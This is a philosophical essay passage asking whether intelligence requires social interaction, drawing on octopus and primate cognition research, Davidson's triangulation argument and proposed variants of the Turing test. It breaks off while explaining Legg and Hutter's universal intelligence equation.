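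A defender of the constitutive claim might reply that thinking keeps the social character it began with. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children first use speech to communicate with other people and then turn it inwards, so that an adult who reasons in words is in a sense conversing with himself. This may describe verbal thought well, but it applies less well to visual puzzles, which deaf children often solve as well as hearing children do despite lower verbal scores. Talking to oneself is also not social interaction in the ordinary sense, which requires two parties.

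A machine can learn without the social interaction that children rely on. Engineers could train the theorem-prover that cannot chat on a library of formal proofs. It would owe a great deal to the mathematicians who wrote them, as language models do to the people who wrote their training texts, but it would not have had to follow anyone's gaze or guess what a teacher meant.

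## Octopuses and other solitary animals

A common octopus never knows its parents. Its mother guards the eggs and dies at about the time they hatch, and the young octopus grows up, hunts and hides alone. Human children learn much of what they know from other people, but octopuses are fairly intelligent without any such company. This makes them a difficult case for the evolutionary claim that intelligence evolved mainly because of the demands of social life.

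### Apes that seemed too clever

Biologists usually call this claim the social intelligence hypothesis, and Edmonds and Gershenson borrowed it for their argument about machines. The primatologist Alison Jolly proposed an early version in 1966, after studying lemurs in Madagascar. The lemurs lived in groups much like those of monkeys but were far worse at learning about objects. Jolly inferred that primates can have a complex social life without being clever with objects, and suggested that this cleverness evolved only in animals that were already social.

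*An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) traces most later research to *The social function of intellect* (1976), a paper by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Humphrey starts with a story about Henry Ford, who sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. The kingpins, which are pivots in the steering, always had years of life left, so Ford concluded they were too good for their job and ordered cheaper ones.

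Humphrey thought natural selection would not give an animal more intellect than it needs, because a large brain uses a lot of energy. But apes could solve difficult problems in laboratories, while finding food in the wild seemed to demand much less of them.

Humphrey proposed that apes need their intellect to deal with each other. Another ape may hide food, bluff or fetch an ally, which a fig tree cannot do. He remarked that Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived, and he compared social life to chess, in which a player has to keep revising her plans as her opponent moves.

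Rivalry could then produce an arms race. Suppose a few monkeys learn to keep food for themselves by looking away from it when others are near. Monkeys that see through this trick will eat better and leave more offspring, and once most of the group can see through it, only a better trick will work. Where monkeys form alliances, a monkey facing a stronger rival also needs to know who will help her and who will help the rival. She has much more to learn in a larger group, because five monkeys form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

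### Dunbar's correlation

In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar tested the idea on 38 genera of primates. For each one he calculated the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the outer part of a mammal's brain, important for learning and memory) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with higher ratios lived in larger groups. His line of best fit was:

log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

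Dunbar's equation predicts groups of about 13 animals for a neocortex ratio of 2 and about 51 for a ratio of 3. He found no such relationship between the neocortex ratio and the share of fruit in the diet.

Among primates, average group size correlates with the proportions of the brain, but neither of these is intelligence. The correlation also doesn't show which came first. Primates may have evolved a larger neocortex to cope with large groups, or the larger neocortex may have evolved for some other reason and then made large groups possible. Both could be true, and *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which "minds shape societies and societies shape minds".

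### What octopuses can do

Jonas Richter and colleagues (2016) gave seven common octopuses an L-shaped container with food inside. After the octopuses had learned to open it, the researchers put it behind a clear partition, and the octopuses had to get it through a tight hole by both pulling and pushing. The researchers then changed the container's starting position, made the partition opaque, and finally varied the position at random. The octopuses slowed down after each change but soon recovered, and all seven mastered every version.

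Octopuses can also change their method when the usual one fails. Roland Anderson and Jennifer Mather found in 2007 that giant Pacific octopuses normally pull Manila clams apart, but drill or chip their way into clams with stronger shells. When the researchers wired the Manila clams shut, the octopuses switched techniques. In an earlier experiment, Mather and Anderson put a floating pill bottle in the tanks of eight octopuses. Two of them repeatedly pushed it away with jets of water, and the current brought it back. The researchers regarded this as play.

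In Indonesia, Julian Finn and colleagues (2009) saw veined octopuses carry coconut shell halves across the seabed and later assemble them into a shelter. The shells do not protect an octopus while it carries them, and they force it to walk awkwardly on stiff arms. So the octopus seems to carry them for the shelter they will provide later.

Octopuses have little social life. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) covers 79 species of cephalopod, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and classes none of the octopuses as living in groups. Cephalopods give their young little or no care after hatching and often die after breeding once. Biologists have recorded cannibalism in at least 21 of the 79 species, and have hardly any data on the others. Members of a cannibalistic species are unlikely to learn much from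 each other.

Not all octopuses live alone. Larger Pacific striped octopuses sometimes share a den, and at a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, octopuses live close together and often fight. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses could learn by watching each other. Octopuses that had seen a trained one choose a red ball over a white one, or the reverse, tended to make the same choice. Critics questioned this interpretation, but if it is right, octopuses have some capacity for social learning that most of them rarely get to use.

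### Predators, clams and the seafloor

Biologists have proposed several non-social explanations of cephalopod intelligence. The ancestors of octopuses lost their external shells, which exposed their soft bodies to fish, so selection may have favoured animals that were good at disguise and at choosing where to hide. It may also have favoured animals that were good at finding and opening prey such as crabs and clams. These explanations are compatible, since octopuses have to avoid predators while they forage.

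Basava and colleagues tested a more general idea, the "asocial brain hypothesis". It comes from a mathematical model developed with primates and humans in mind. In the model, a larger brain uses more energy but holds more useful knowledge, which an animal can acquire by trial and error or from others. This knowledge improves its chances of surviving and breeding. If the surroundings contain enough food to make learning worthwhile, larger brains evolve even in animals that learn alone. For such animals, the model predicts that brain size correlates with rich surroundings but not with living in groups.

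The researchers registered their predictions in advance and accounted for body size and shared ancestry. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water, and this relationship was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Species in shallow water also tended to have larger brains. Species that swim in schools tended to have smaller brains than solitary ones, but the data are compatible with no difference. The result was similar among the 54 squid and cuttlefish species alone, so it was not due only to big-brained octopuses.

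This is good evidence against a general link between group life and brain size, but weaker evidence about what produced large brains in cephalopods. Living on the seafloor is only a rough indicator of plentiful food and complex surroundings. Basava and colleagues point out that cephalopods with larger brains may also have been better able to move into such places. The data on predators were too patchy to show how much predators mattered. The 79 species are about a tenth of those alive today, and the researchers had measurements from only one animal for most of them.

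### Fruit or company

Jolly and Humphrey developed the hypothesis for primates, but the evidence is disputed even for them. Alex DeCasien was convinced by Dunbar's result when she learned about it as an undergraduate, but she later came across two conflicting studies, which she describes in the blog post *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. One concluded that monogamous primates had the largest brains, and the other concluded that species in which several males and several females mate with one another did. Both teams considered their results support for the social brain hypothesis, the version of the idea that concerns brain size. If either result counts as support, the hypothesis predicts very little until someone specifies which kind of social life is most demanding.

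DeCasien and colleagues (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. They classified each species by diet and by several measures of social life, including group size and mating system, and allowed for body size and ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while none of the social measures predicted brain size. DeCasien suggests that fruit is harder to find than leaves, because it grows in patches and ripens at particular times, and that primates often have to remove it from a tough skin. But fruit also provides more energy, so it may explain how a primate can fuel a large brain rather than why it needs one.

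Later analyses give the social explanation more support. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the usual statistical methods assume that species adapt instantly to a new way of life. They studied 128 species with a method that estimates how long adaptation takes. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size left unexplained.

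In their model, lineages in which several males and females mate within a group would evolve brains about three times as large, for their body size, as lineages in which females live separately within a male's range. That difference would take 73 million years to develop, the full span of the primate family tree they used, and no species has kept one mating system for that long. However, group size, the measure in Dunbar's original correlation, had a slightly negative effect on brain size. The difference between diets also seemed to come more from brains shrinking in leaf-eaters than from brains growing in fruit-eaters, perhaps because eating leaves requires a large gut that uses a lot of energy.

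Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life correlates consistently with neocortex size and absolute brain size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to body size. DeCasien did not use Dunbar's neocortex ratio, so her result doesn't directly contradict his, but it does contradict the broader claim that social life explains why some primates have large brains for their size.

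### Puzzle boxes in nine zoos

All these studies measure brains. Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) tested behaviour instead. They gave 140 animals from 39 carnivore species in nine North American zoos a steel mesh box with the animal's favourite food inside. To get the food, the animal had to slide a bolt and open the door. If social life produces general intelligence, social species should also be better at mechanical problems like this one.

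Forty-nine animals (35%) opened the box. Nine of the thirteen bears succeeded, but none of the five mongooses did. Species with larger brains for their body size did significantly better. Black bears live alone and banded mongooses live in groups of about 24, but across all 39 species, neither group size nor a simple division into solitary and social species made a detectable difference. Successful animals opened the box faster in later trials, so they were probably learning how it worked and not just battering it.

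The experiment used a single problem and at most nine animals of each species, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of social life. *Big Cat Coalitions*, a study of cats' brains, cites an experiment in which lions, which live in groups, did better with a similar box than solitary leopards and tigers did. These cats are more closely related than a bear and a mongoose, but three species are not many. Solitary bears still solved a problem that many social carnivores could not.

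### Magpies in large and small groups

The best behavioural evidence for a link between social life and intelligence comes from wild Australian magpies in Perth. Ashton and colleagues tested 56 birds from 14 groups of 3 to 12 members. Each magpie had to reach food by going around a barrier instead of pecking straight at it, learn which colour of lid covered food, learn the opposite rule when the colours switched, and remember which of several wells held food. Birds that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and birds from larger groups did better overall. Females that did better also raised young more successfully.

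Ashton and colleagues found that differences in food intake, body size, fear of new objects and time spent on the tasks did not explain the result. They also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after leaving the nest, and the advantage of a large group appeared only as the birds grew older. This suggests that growing up in a large group improves a magpie's performance, and that the link may not be only due to clever parents having both large groups and clever chicks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not assign magpies to groups at random.

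Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the ability common to the four tasks was intelligence, since a bird that was keener on the food might also do better at all of them. He also points out that the study is about whether company trains an individual, not whether it selects for cleverer individuals over many generations. The study therefore mainly supports a moderate claim about development. Magpies in small groups are still competent, so it gives no reason to think that company is necessary for intelligence.

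Later work on these magpies suggests that the kind of contact matters. In *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, the number of birds whose calls a fledgling responded to predicted its later performance better than group size did. However, *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* reports that birds in conflict with more members of their group performed worse. In *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026) gave adults food tasks and found no benefit from contact with birds outside their group.

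Research across species gives fairly good support for a link between social life and intelligence. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, combined 584 results from 103 studies and found a positive relationship overall between social life and cognition. But the real relationship may be weaker. Nakagawa and Mizuno, who reviewed 28 meta-analytical papers on animal cognition, warn that many of the original studies are small and that researchers rarely report finding no effect. Most of the studies that Speechley and colleagues combined were also of mammals and birds. According to Basava and colleagues, the only invertebrates included were insects, so none of the data came from octopuses.

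### Brain size and intelligence

Much of this debate relies on brain size, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Large animals have large brains partly to control their large bodies. A sperm whale's brain can weigh 9 kilograms, about six times as much as ours. Researchers therefore adjust for body size, but then a species can seem to become more intelligent just by evolving a smaller body.

Brain volume is also a poor guide to what a brain contains. Some crows and their relatives perform as well as primates with much larger brains, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* attributes this to similar numbers of neurons in the corresponding part of the brain. Octopuses are even harder to assess by brain volume because most of their roughly 500 million neurons are in their arms, and Basava and colleagues measured only the central nervous system. An octopus's arm can explore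 a crevice with little guidance from the brain, so it isn't obvious that a measure of the animal's capacity to solve problems should exclude the arms.

Brain size predicted success with the puzzle box, so it has some value as a measure of intelligence. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports a similar relationship among songbirds and their relatives. But a correlation between social life and brain size, or the lack of one, is at best indirect evidence about how social life relates to intelligence.

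### Origins and requirements

The social intelligence hypothesis holds that our ancestors became intelligent because they had to outwit and cooperate with each other. Even if this is entirely right about humans, it does not show that every intelligence needs social life, because an ability that evolved in one lineage for dealing with rivals may arise some other way in another.

The evidence from animals could therefore suggest that social life is the usual cause of intelligence without showing that it is required. If nine out of ten intelligent lineages had become intelligent through group life, the evolutionary claim would be a good generalisation, but the tenth would refute the universal claim that intelligence can evolve only through group life.

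Octopuses are better candidates for such an exception than solitary mammals. An adult orangutan spends much of its time alone, but it spent its first seven or eight years with its mother and descends from other primates, many of them social. A defender of the universal claim can therefore argue that it inherited a mind adapted to social life. This argument is much less plausible for octopuses, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived over 500 million years ago, and among living cephalopods only squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives form schools.

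Another reply is that octopuses do have some social interaction, since they mate, fight and hide from predators. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford, in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, argue that even solitary animals have to compete with others of their own kind, and that this may select for intelligence. A chase between an octopus and an eel is also an interaction, since each responds to the other. If predators drove the evolution of octopus intelligence, other agents played an important part in it.

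This reply saves the universal claim by weakening it. Nearly every animal has to deal with predators, prey or rivals, including many that nobody considers intelligent. If this is all that "social" means, the claim no longer implies that an intelligent being needs companions, a culture or conversation. The reply also doesn't explain everything octopuses do. Getting into a clam that somebody has wired shut, for example, is a mechanical problem that doesn't require outwitting another animal.

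### Is the octopus general enough?

Octopuses are a counterexample to the claim that all intelligence requires social interaction only if their intelligence is at least somewhat general. They do pursue several kinds of goals, including finding food, avoiding predators and building shelters. They can also cope with unfamiliar situations. In captivity, octopuses have pulled an L-shaped container through a hole in a sheet of plastic, a task they would not have faced in the wild.

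A sceptic could say that these are separate specialised skills. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart and colleagues, 2017) explains that this is a natural way to think about animals, because evolution could easily add one specialised ability after another without producing a general one. The container and the wired clam both require an octopus to get food out of something, which octopuses do routinely. Even carrying coconut shells might be a fairly fixed habit, as carrying a shell is for a hermit crab. Octopuses also have surprising gaps in their abilities. In the 1960s Martin Wells found that they could not learn to tell a heavy object from a light one by touch.

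We could partly answer the sceptic by giving many octopuses a variety of tasks and seeing whether the same individuals did well at all of them, as the magpies did. But the sceptic's standard may be too high. Humans also have specialised skills and surprising gaps, and the octopuses adapted each time the researchers changed the problem. If we accept that intelligence comes in degrees, as French did when he ranked dogs above sparrows, an octopus has a modest amount of it.

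That refutes the claim that no intelligence can evolve without group life, but it doesn't show that an intelligence like ours could. In the model behind the asocial brain hypothesis, brains and knowledge grow together in a runaway process only under a narrow range of conditions, in which animals rely very heavily on learning from each other. A common octopus lives for a year or two, has to discover nearly everything for itself, and doesn't pass on what it learns. This is a good reason not to expect solitary animals to evolve anything like mathematics. But the obstacle is how much an animal can learn in one short life with the energy it gets from the food it can catch, and a solitary learner with far more time and energy might not face it.

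## A thinker who has never met another

A common octopus grows up alone, but it still has to deal with predators and eventually a mate. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, retells the philosopher Donald Weiss's story of a more isolated creature. Arthur, a superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth. He has no language and knows of no other creature, although people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and hammers it, but it doesn't soften as he evidently expects. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces, then sits still for fifteen minutes, staring straight ahead. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again, hammers it into shape and cooks himself a meal.

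Weiss thought that anyone who saw this would have strong evidence that Arthur reflects on his own beliefs. Davidson's position implies that Arthur has no beliefs, because he has never communicated with anyone. If Weiss is right, the constitutive claim is false, since Arthur thinks without having had any social interaction. Watching Arthur for longer would not settle the matter, because Weiss and Davidson could agree about everything he does and still disagree about whether it amounts to thinking.

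### Following a rule alone

The idea that thinking requires other people draws heavily on *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) by the Austrian-born philosopher Wittgenstein. He pointed out that following a rule must differ from thinking you are following it. Suppose Arthur sorts shells into a red heap and a yellow heap, and one evening puts an orange shell on the red heap. If whatever seems right to him is right, he cannot make a mistake, but a rule must be possible to break. Wittgenstein also described obeying a rule as a custom. Readers still dispute whether he meant that a rule needs several people or only a regular practice, which one person could have.

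In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned the point into a puzzle about addition. In his example, a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. She can't refute the sceptic by pointing to her earlier sums, because they fit both operations. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't help either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so knowing what she will say doesn't establish what she ought to say.

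On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about the woman considered alone settles what she meant. Her answers count as right or wrong because other people compare them with their own. They accept that she means addition if she agrees with them often enough, and they correct her when she doesn't. Kripke did not clearly endorse this view. Davidson was not sure that Wittgenstein held it either, and remarks that perhaps no one does.

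As Davidson reads him, Kripke seems to allow that Robinson Crusoe could count as speaking a language if other people could include him in their society, even if they never do. The observers behind the mirrors could then judge that Arthur sorts shells as they would. On this view, Arthur would need other people as a standard of comparison, but he would not need to interact with them.

Simon Blackburn objected in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that a community is no better off than an individual. A whole town has also done only a finite number of sums, so the sceptic can suggest that everyone there means a variant of addition that will give different answers from ours tomorrow. Blackburn compared the stages of one person's life to the members of a community. If townspeople can tell what is right from what seems right by correcting each other, a solitary person can do the same by correcting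 on Tuesday what she did on Monday.

I think Blackburn's objection succeeds. One could reply that on Tuesday she may just have changed her mind, since nobody independent checks her, but the people of a town could also change their minds with nobody independent to check them. Having more people makes a mistake likelier to come to light, but this practical advantage doesn't explain how there can be a mistake in the first place.

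### The argument from error

Davidson also thought that Arthur needs company, but not because a speaker has to do as others do. If there were only two speakers in the world, and one spoke Sherpa and the other English, he says they could still understand each other. He uses "thoughts" to mean beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states, which are all about something being so. His argument, first set out in the 1982 essay *Rational Animals*, has three premises.

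1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the idea that a belief can be mistaken.
3. A creature can have the idea of being mistaken only if it has communicated with another creature about things to which both respond.

It follows that a creature that has never communicated with another has no thoughts.

The first premise is fairly easy to accept, because nobody can fear that a cat has gone up a tree without believing many things about cats and trees.

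Davidson argues that having beliefs requires the idea of a mistake. He gives the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties it and finds none. A creature without the idea of a mistake could be startled by this. But to be surprised, the man has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now finds, so he has to believe that his earlier belief was false. Davidson holds that any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be open to surprises of this kind. A mouse is very good at telling cats from trees, but on his view it has no concept of a cat, because it can't understand the idea of mistaking something for a cat.

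This is already open to doubt. A three-year-old who fails a false-belief task does not seem to understand that someone else can be wrong about where a toy is, but it would be odd to deny that she believes her own toy is in the box. Davidson could reply that she has some idea of being wrong herself, since she is surprised when she finds the box empty. But then Arthur, who stopped and stared when the metal would not soften, seems to have that idea too.

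Davidson supports the premise about communication with a comparison. A man bolted to the ground can see which direction things are in but can't work out how far away they are. If he can move, he can sight an object from two places, measure the distance between those places and calculate how far away the object is. Surveyors call this triangulation. Davidson thinks the idea of a world independent of our beliefs also needs two points of view, belonging to two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other. Suppose a monkey has learned that another monkey's call goes with lions. If it hears the call and no lion appears, its expectation fails, and the idea that somebody has made a mistake could apply. Davidson doesn't think monkeys have that idea. He thinks a creature can have it only if it can talk with another about the lion.

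He knew that this was not a proof. In 1982 he admitted that he did not know how to show that communication is the only source of the idea, and offered the comparison "in place of an argument". In the introduction to the 2001 book he still denied having "anything like a demonstration or proof" that thought depends on language, and said his reasons rested partly on what we know about creatures like us.

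### What a thought is about

The philosopher Martin Montminy points out that Davidson has a separate reason, concerning what a thought is about, for denying thoughts to a solitary creature.

Suppose a child learns to say "table" whenever she sees one. Her response has a long chain of causes, including the table, the light it reflects, the pattern on her retina and the activity in her nerves. We naturally say that she is responding to the table, but the pattern on her retina produces the response more reliably than the table does. Davidson thinks that she counts as responding to the table because a teacher responds to it too. If we draw one line back from the child and another from the teacher, they cross at the table. A creature on its own has no second line to cross the first, so Davidson thinks there would be no answer to the question of what it was thinking about, rather than an answer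 we could never find out.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, replies that two creatures' reactions have too many causes in common to single one out. When two people watching the news on television cry out at the same moment, the common causes of their cries include the screen, the signal, the studio and some event on the other side of the world. If they are looking at a cow instead, the common causes include whatever produced cows. A second creature does rule out the retina, because each creature has its own retinas, but it doesn't rule out these other causes.

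A solitary creature can also rule out its own retina as the thing it is thinking about. Arthur sees the metal, feels its weight and hears it ring under the hammer. These experiences reach him through different sense organs, but the metal is a cause of all of them. He is still left with several candidates, but so are the people watching television, and his position seems no worse than theirs.

### Finding one's own mistakes

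The obvious objection to Davidson is that a creature can discover its mistakes by observing the world, without anybody's help. Ludwig describes someone who thinks he sees a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, he sees only a small withered tree. He also believes that men do not turn into trees and that trees do not spring up in two minutes, so he has to give up one of his beliefs, and the natural choice is the belief that there was a man. His own earlier and later views of the hillside provide the two perspectives that Davidson wanted.

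The surveying comparison favours this objection. The man bolted to the ground wouldn't need a companion if he could move, because a surveyor can take both sightings alone by walking from one end of the line to the other.

Davidson replies that a creature can learn, and change its behaviour in ways that keep it alive, without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is so. A rat that stops pressing a lever when the food stops coming need not think that it was wrong about the lever. Perhaps Arthur learns only in this way, though his behaviour is more complicated. But the same doubt applies to correction by others. A dog scolded for sitting on the sofa may stop without thinking that it had been mistaken about sofas. A creature discovers a mistake, in company or alone, by remembering what it believed and comparing that with what it now finds. Davidson gives no reason why only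 a creature with company could do this.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that the idea of a mistake comes only from communication, which Davidson admitted he could not prove. Human children may well get the idea by talking with people who disagree with them. That would support the developmental claim about human beings, but Arthur is not a human child, and the constitutive claim depends only on whether he is possible.

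Ludwig has another objection, which applies even if the idea of a mistake requires language. Having a concept is an ability, so it depends on what a creature can do now, not on how it gained that ability. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* similarly argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate with somebody, not that it must already have done so. Arthur might satisfy this weaker condition without having met anyone, if he could learn to talk with the people behind the mirrors on the day they let him out.

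### How much company the claim requires

Even if Davidson is right, his claim requires much less company than people usually have in mind when they say that intelligence is social. One other creature is enough, and the interaction can be in the past, because he rules out only a Crusoe who has never communicated with anybody. The two must respond to each other and to things around them, and each must be able to interpret what the other says, but they need not use the same words. Davidson's mother kept a record of the language he spoke at the age of three. Nobody else in the family spoke it, but he and his mother understood each other.

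A poor conversationalist could easily meet this condition. A man who speaks haltingly, misses every joke and has only ever talked to his sister has had all the interaction Davidson requires, but he might do very badly in a Turing test. So even if thought does require interaction, a thinker need not be able to pass for an ordinary person in front of a stranger. But on Davidson's view, a fully non-social system, which couldn't interpret anyone, would have no thoughts, however well it solved problems.

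A creature without thoughts could still solve problems. Davidson grants that it may tell things apart, learn, generalise and interact with the world in complex ways. He compares attributing beliefs to such a creature with explaining a heat-seeking missile's behaviour by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. If he is right about Arthur, we should stop saying that Arthur believed the fire was too cold, but Arthur still hammered the metal just as well.

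### What a typed conversation leaves out

Davidson applied these ideas to machines in a 1990 paper, *Turing's Test*. A computer thinks only if it means something by its answers. The judge in Turing's game sees only the words, which a machine might put together correctly without meaning anything by them. To find out whether the machine's word "apple" refers to apples, the judge would have to observe how its responses depend on apples and other things in a world they share. The machine would also need a history of dealing with such things and with other speakers. Davidson had no objection to judging a machine by its behaviour, but he thought Turing's game hides too much of it.

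On this view, GPT-4.5's success at small talk with students in San Diego is little evidence of whether it thinks, because the judges could not see it deal with any objects. A machine with cameras and arms that discussed the contents of a kitchen while tidying it, for example, might provide better evidence.

*In Defence of a Reciprocal Turing Test* (Mallory, 2020) replies that we have the same problem with a pen pal, whose letters can't prove that he learned his words in the normal way. This is true, but we know a lot about how pen pals learn to speak. Mallory also points out that Turing wanted to educate his machine rather than install its knowledge, so it would have had the sort of history Davidson asks for.

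Davidson's demand suits "apple" better than "prime number", since numbers don't cause anyone's responses, so it is hard to see how a judge could apply it to the theorem-prover that cannot chat. As Ludwig reconstructs Davidson's position, a creature that cannot think about its surroundings cannot think about anything. On that reading, Davidson would probably deny that the theorem-prover thinks about primes, though a mathematician reading its proofs might find the reason strange.

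### The reciprocal Turing test

Mallory finds it odd that only the judge in Turing's game has to assess the other participants, because the judge is also the only participant whose intelligence everybody takes for granted. If human-like intelligence includes the ability to recognise other intelligent beings, a machine that has it should be able to do the judge's job as well as satisfy the judge. Mallory explicitly limits the argument to human-like intelligence and says that a cat may be intelligent in some other sense.

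The test would resemble speed dating. People and machines would talk privately in pairs, in two rounds of five-minute conversations. They could gossip about the others and refer back to what they said before. At the end, each participant would say which of the others were people and which were machines. With *n* participants, the conversations would take 5*n*(*n* − 1) minutes if only one pair talked at a time, so ten participants would need seven and a half hours.

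The organisers then draw a diagram of who recognised whom and look for violations of two conditions. Recognition should be symmetric, so that if Ann recognises Ben, Ben recognises Ann. It should also be transitive, so that if Ann recognises Ben and Ben recognises Carl, Ann recognises Carl. Mallory illustrates transitivity with a cat that seems to regard the robot vacuum cleaner as intelligent. We think less of the cat's intelligence because we don't share its opinion of the vacuum cleaner. Being a good judge is not enough either, since the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots distinguish people from machines quite well and nobody thinks the puzzles are intelligent.

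In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2022) proposes a similar arrangement in which humans and machines judge each other, and argues that simple deceptions would be less likely to succeed. Mallory wrote in 2020 that we were far from having machines that could pass the reciprocal test. Some language models have since passed for people, and others have usually picked out the dialogue between humans, but these results don't show whether one model could do both halves of the test in the same session.

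A capable machine that nobody recognises can fail in two ways. If it recognises the people and they don't recognise it, symmetry fails, but the diagram doesn't show whose mistake this is. If it recognises nobody either, it violates neither symmetry nor transitivity and has no links to anyone. Mallory gives a mathematical example of this second case, a relation on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 that holds between 1 and 2 in both directions and between each of them and itself, but never involves 3. The relation is symmetric and transitive, yet 3 is not related even to itself. Arthur, who has no language, would be in the position of 3.

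Mallory allows that thoughtful, intelligent beings might fail the test, so passing is sufficient but not necessary for intelligence. This is in some tension with Mallory's claim that intelligence consists in being "the kind of thing" that both gives and receives such recognition. Perhaps "the kind of thing" means that others would recognise it in suitable conditions, which would bring Mallory close to Proudfoot's reading of Turing. If actual recognition were necessary, a group could make people unintelligent by refusing to recognise them. Mallory raises this objection, noting that people have denied that members of certain groups were intelligent human beings. They were wrong, so there must have been a fact about those people's intelligence that did not depend on others recognising it.

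### The community-based test

Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, objects to Turing's game for a different reason. A machine passes by pretending to be human, but it isn't clear why intelligence should have much to do with pretending. Some birds pretend to be injured to lure predators away from the nest, but biologists usually consider this instinct. Besides, hardly anyone has a reason to build a machine that conceals what it is, except to pass the test.

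Pantsar would instead introduce a machine into an existing online community and let it do what the members do. In a community of mathematicians, it might write papers and correspond about them for a couple of years. The members don't know that one of them is a machine or that a test is taking place. The researchers question them only at the end. If several newcomers joined at the same time, the members have to say which one was the machine. If the machine was the only newcomer, they can rate the intelligence of various members, and the machine passes if they don't rate it below the others.

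This removes less deception than the paper's title suggests. The machine still needs a human-sounding name, an email address and perhaps a university affiliation. Pantsar accepts this deception and objects only to designing the machine to say misleading things. If a colleague asked whether it was a computer, it would answer truthfully, and it would fail the test because the colleague had already become suspicious. Nobody had run the test when Pantsar described it, and he recognises that secretly placing a machine in a community raises ethical problems.

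The test is easier than Turing's for a specialist, because Pantsar doesn't require general intelligence. A machine can show mathematical intelligence among mathematicians without being able to discuss unrelated subjects such as the weather. It could even pass as a poor conversationalist if the other members were no better. The theorem-prover that cannot converse would still have trouble, because it could submit proofs but not answer a referee's questions about them.

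If the members identify a capable machine as a machine, it fails, but Pantsar doesn't conclude that it lacks intelligence. They may have recognised it by some irrelevant sign and then dismissed it because it was a machine, which he counts as an error of the test. The community's role is to detect intelligence that the machine already has or lacks, so his proposal relies on the evidential claim, not the constitutive one. The result can also depend on which question the researchers ask. Mathematicians who suspected a newcomer because no human could prove so much in a year would identify it as the machine, and it would fail. If asked to rate its intelligence instead, they might rank it first.

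## A mathematical definition of intelligence with no other agents in it

The tests that Turing, Mallory and Pantsar proposed all need people to judge the machine. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that needs no judge and applies equally to humans, dogs, flies and programs. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this phrase into an equation.

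### The equation

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They use rewards, as experimenters do with animals, because they can't assume that the agent understands language.

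In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and gets a reward if it was right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent's interaction with its environment isn't social, because coins have no goals.

An agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

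- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of signals.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
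- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high one.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra digit in the shortest program halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. People already get credit for using this principle on IQ tests. For example, the expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

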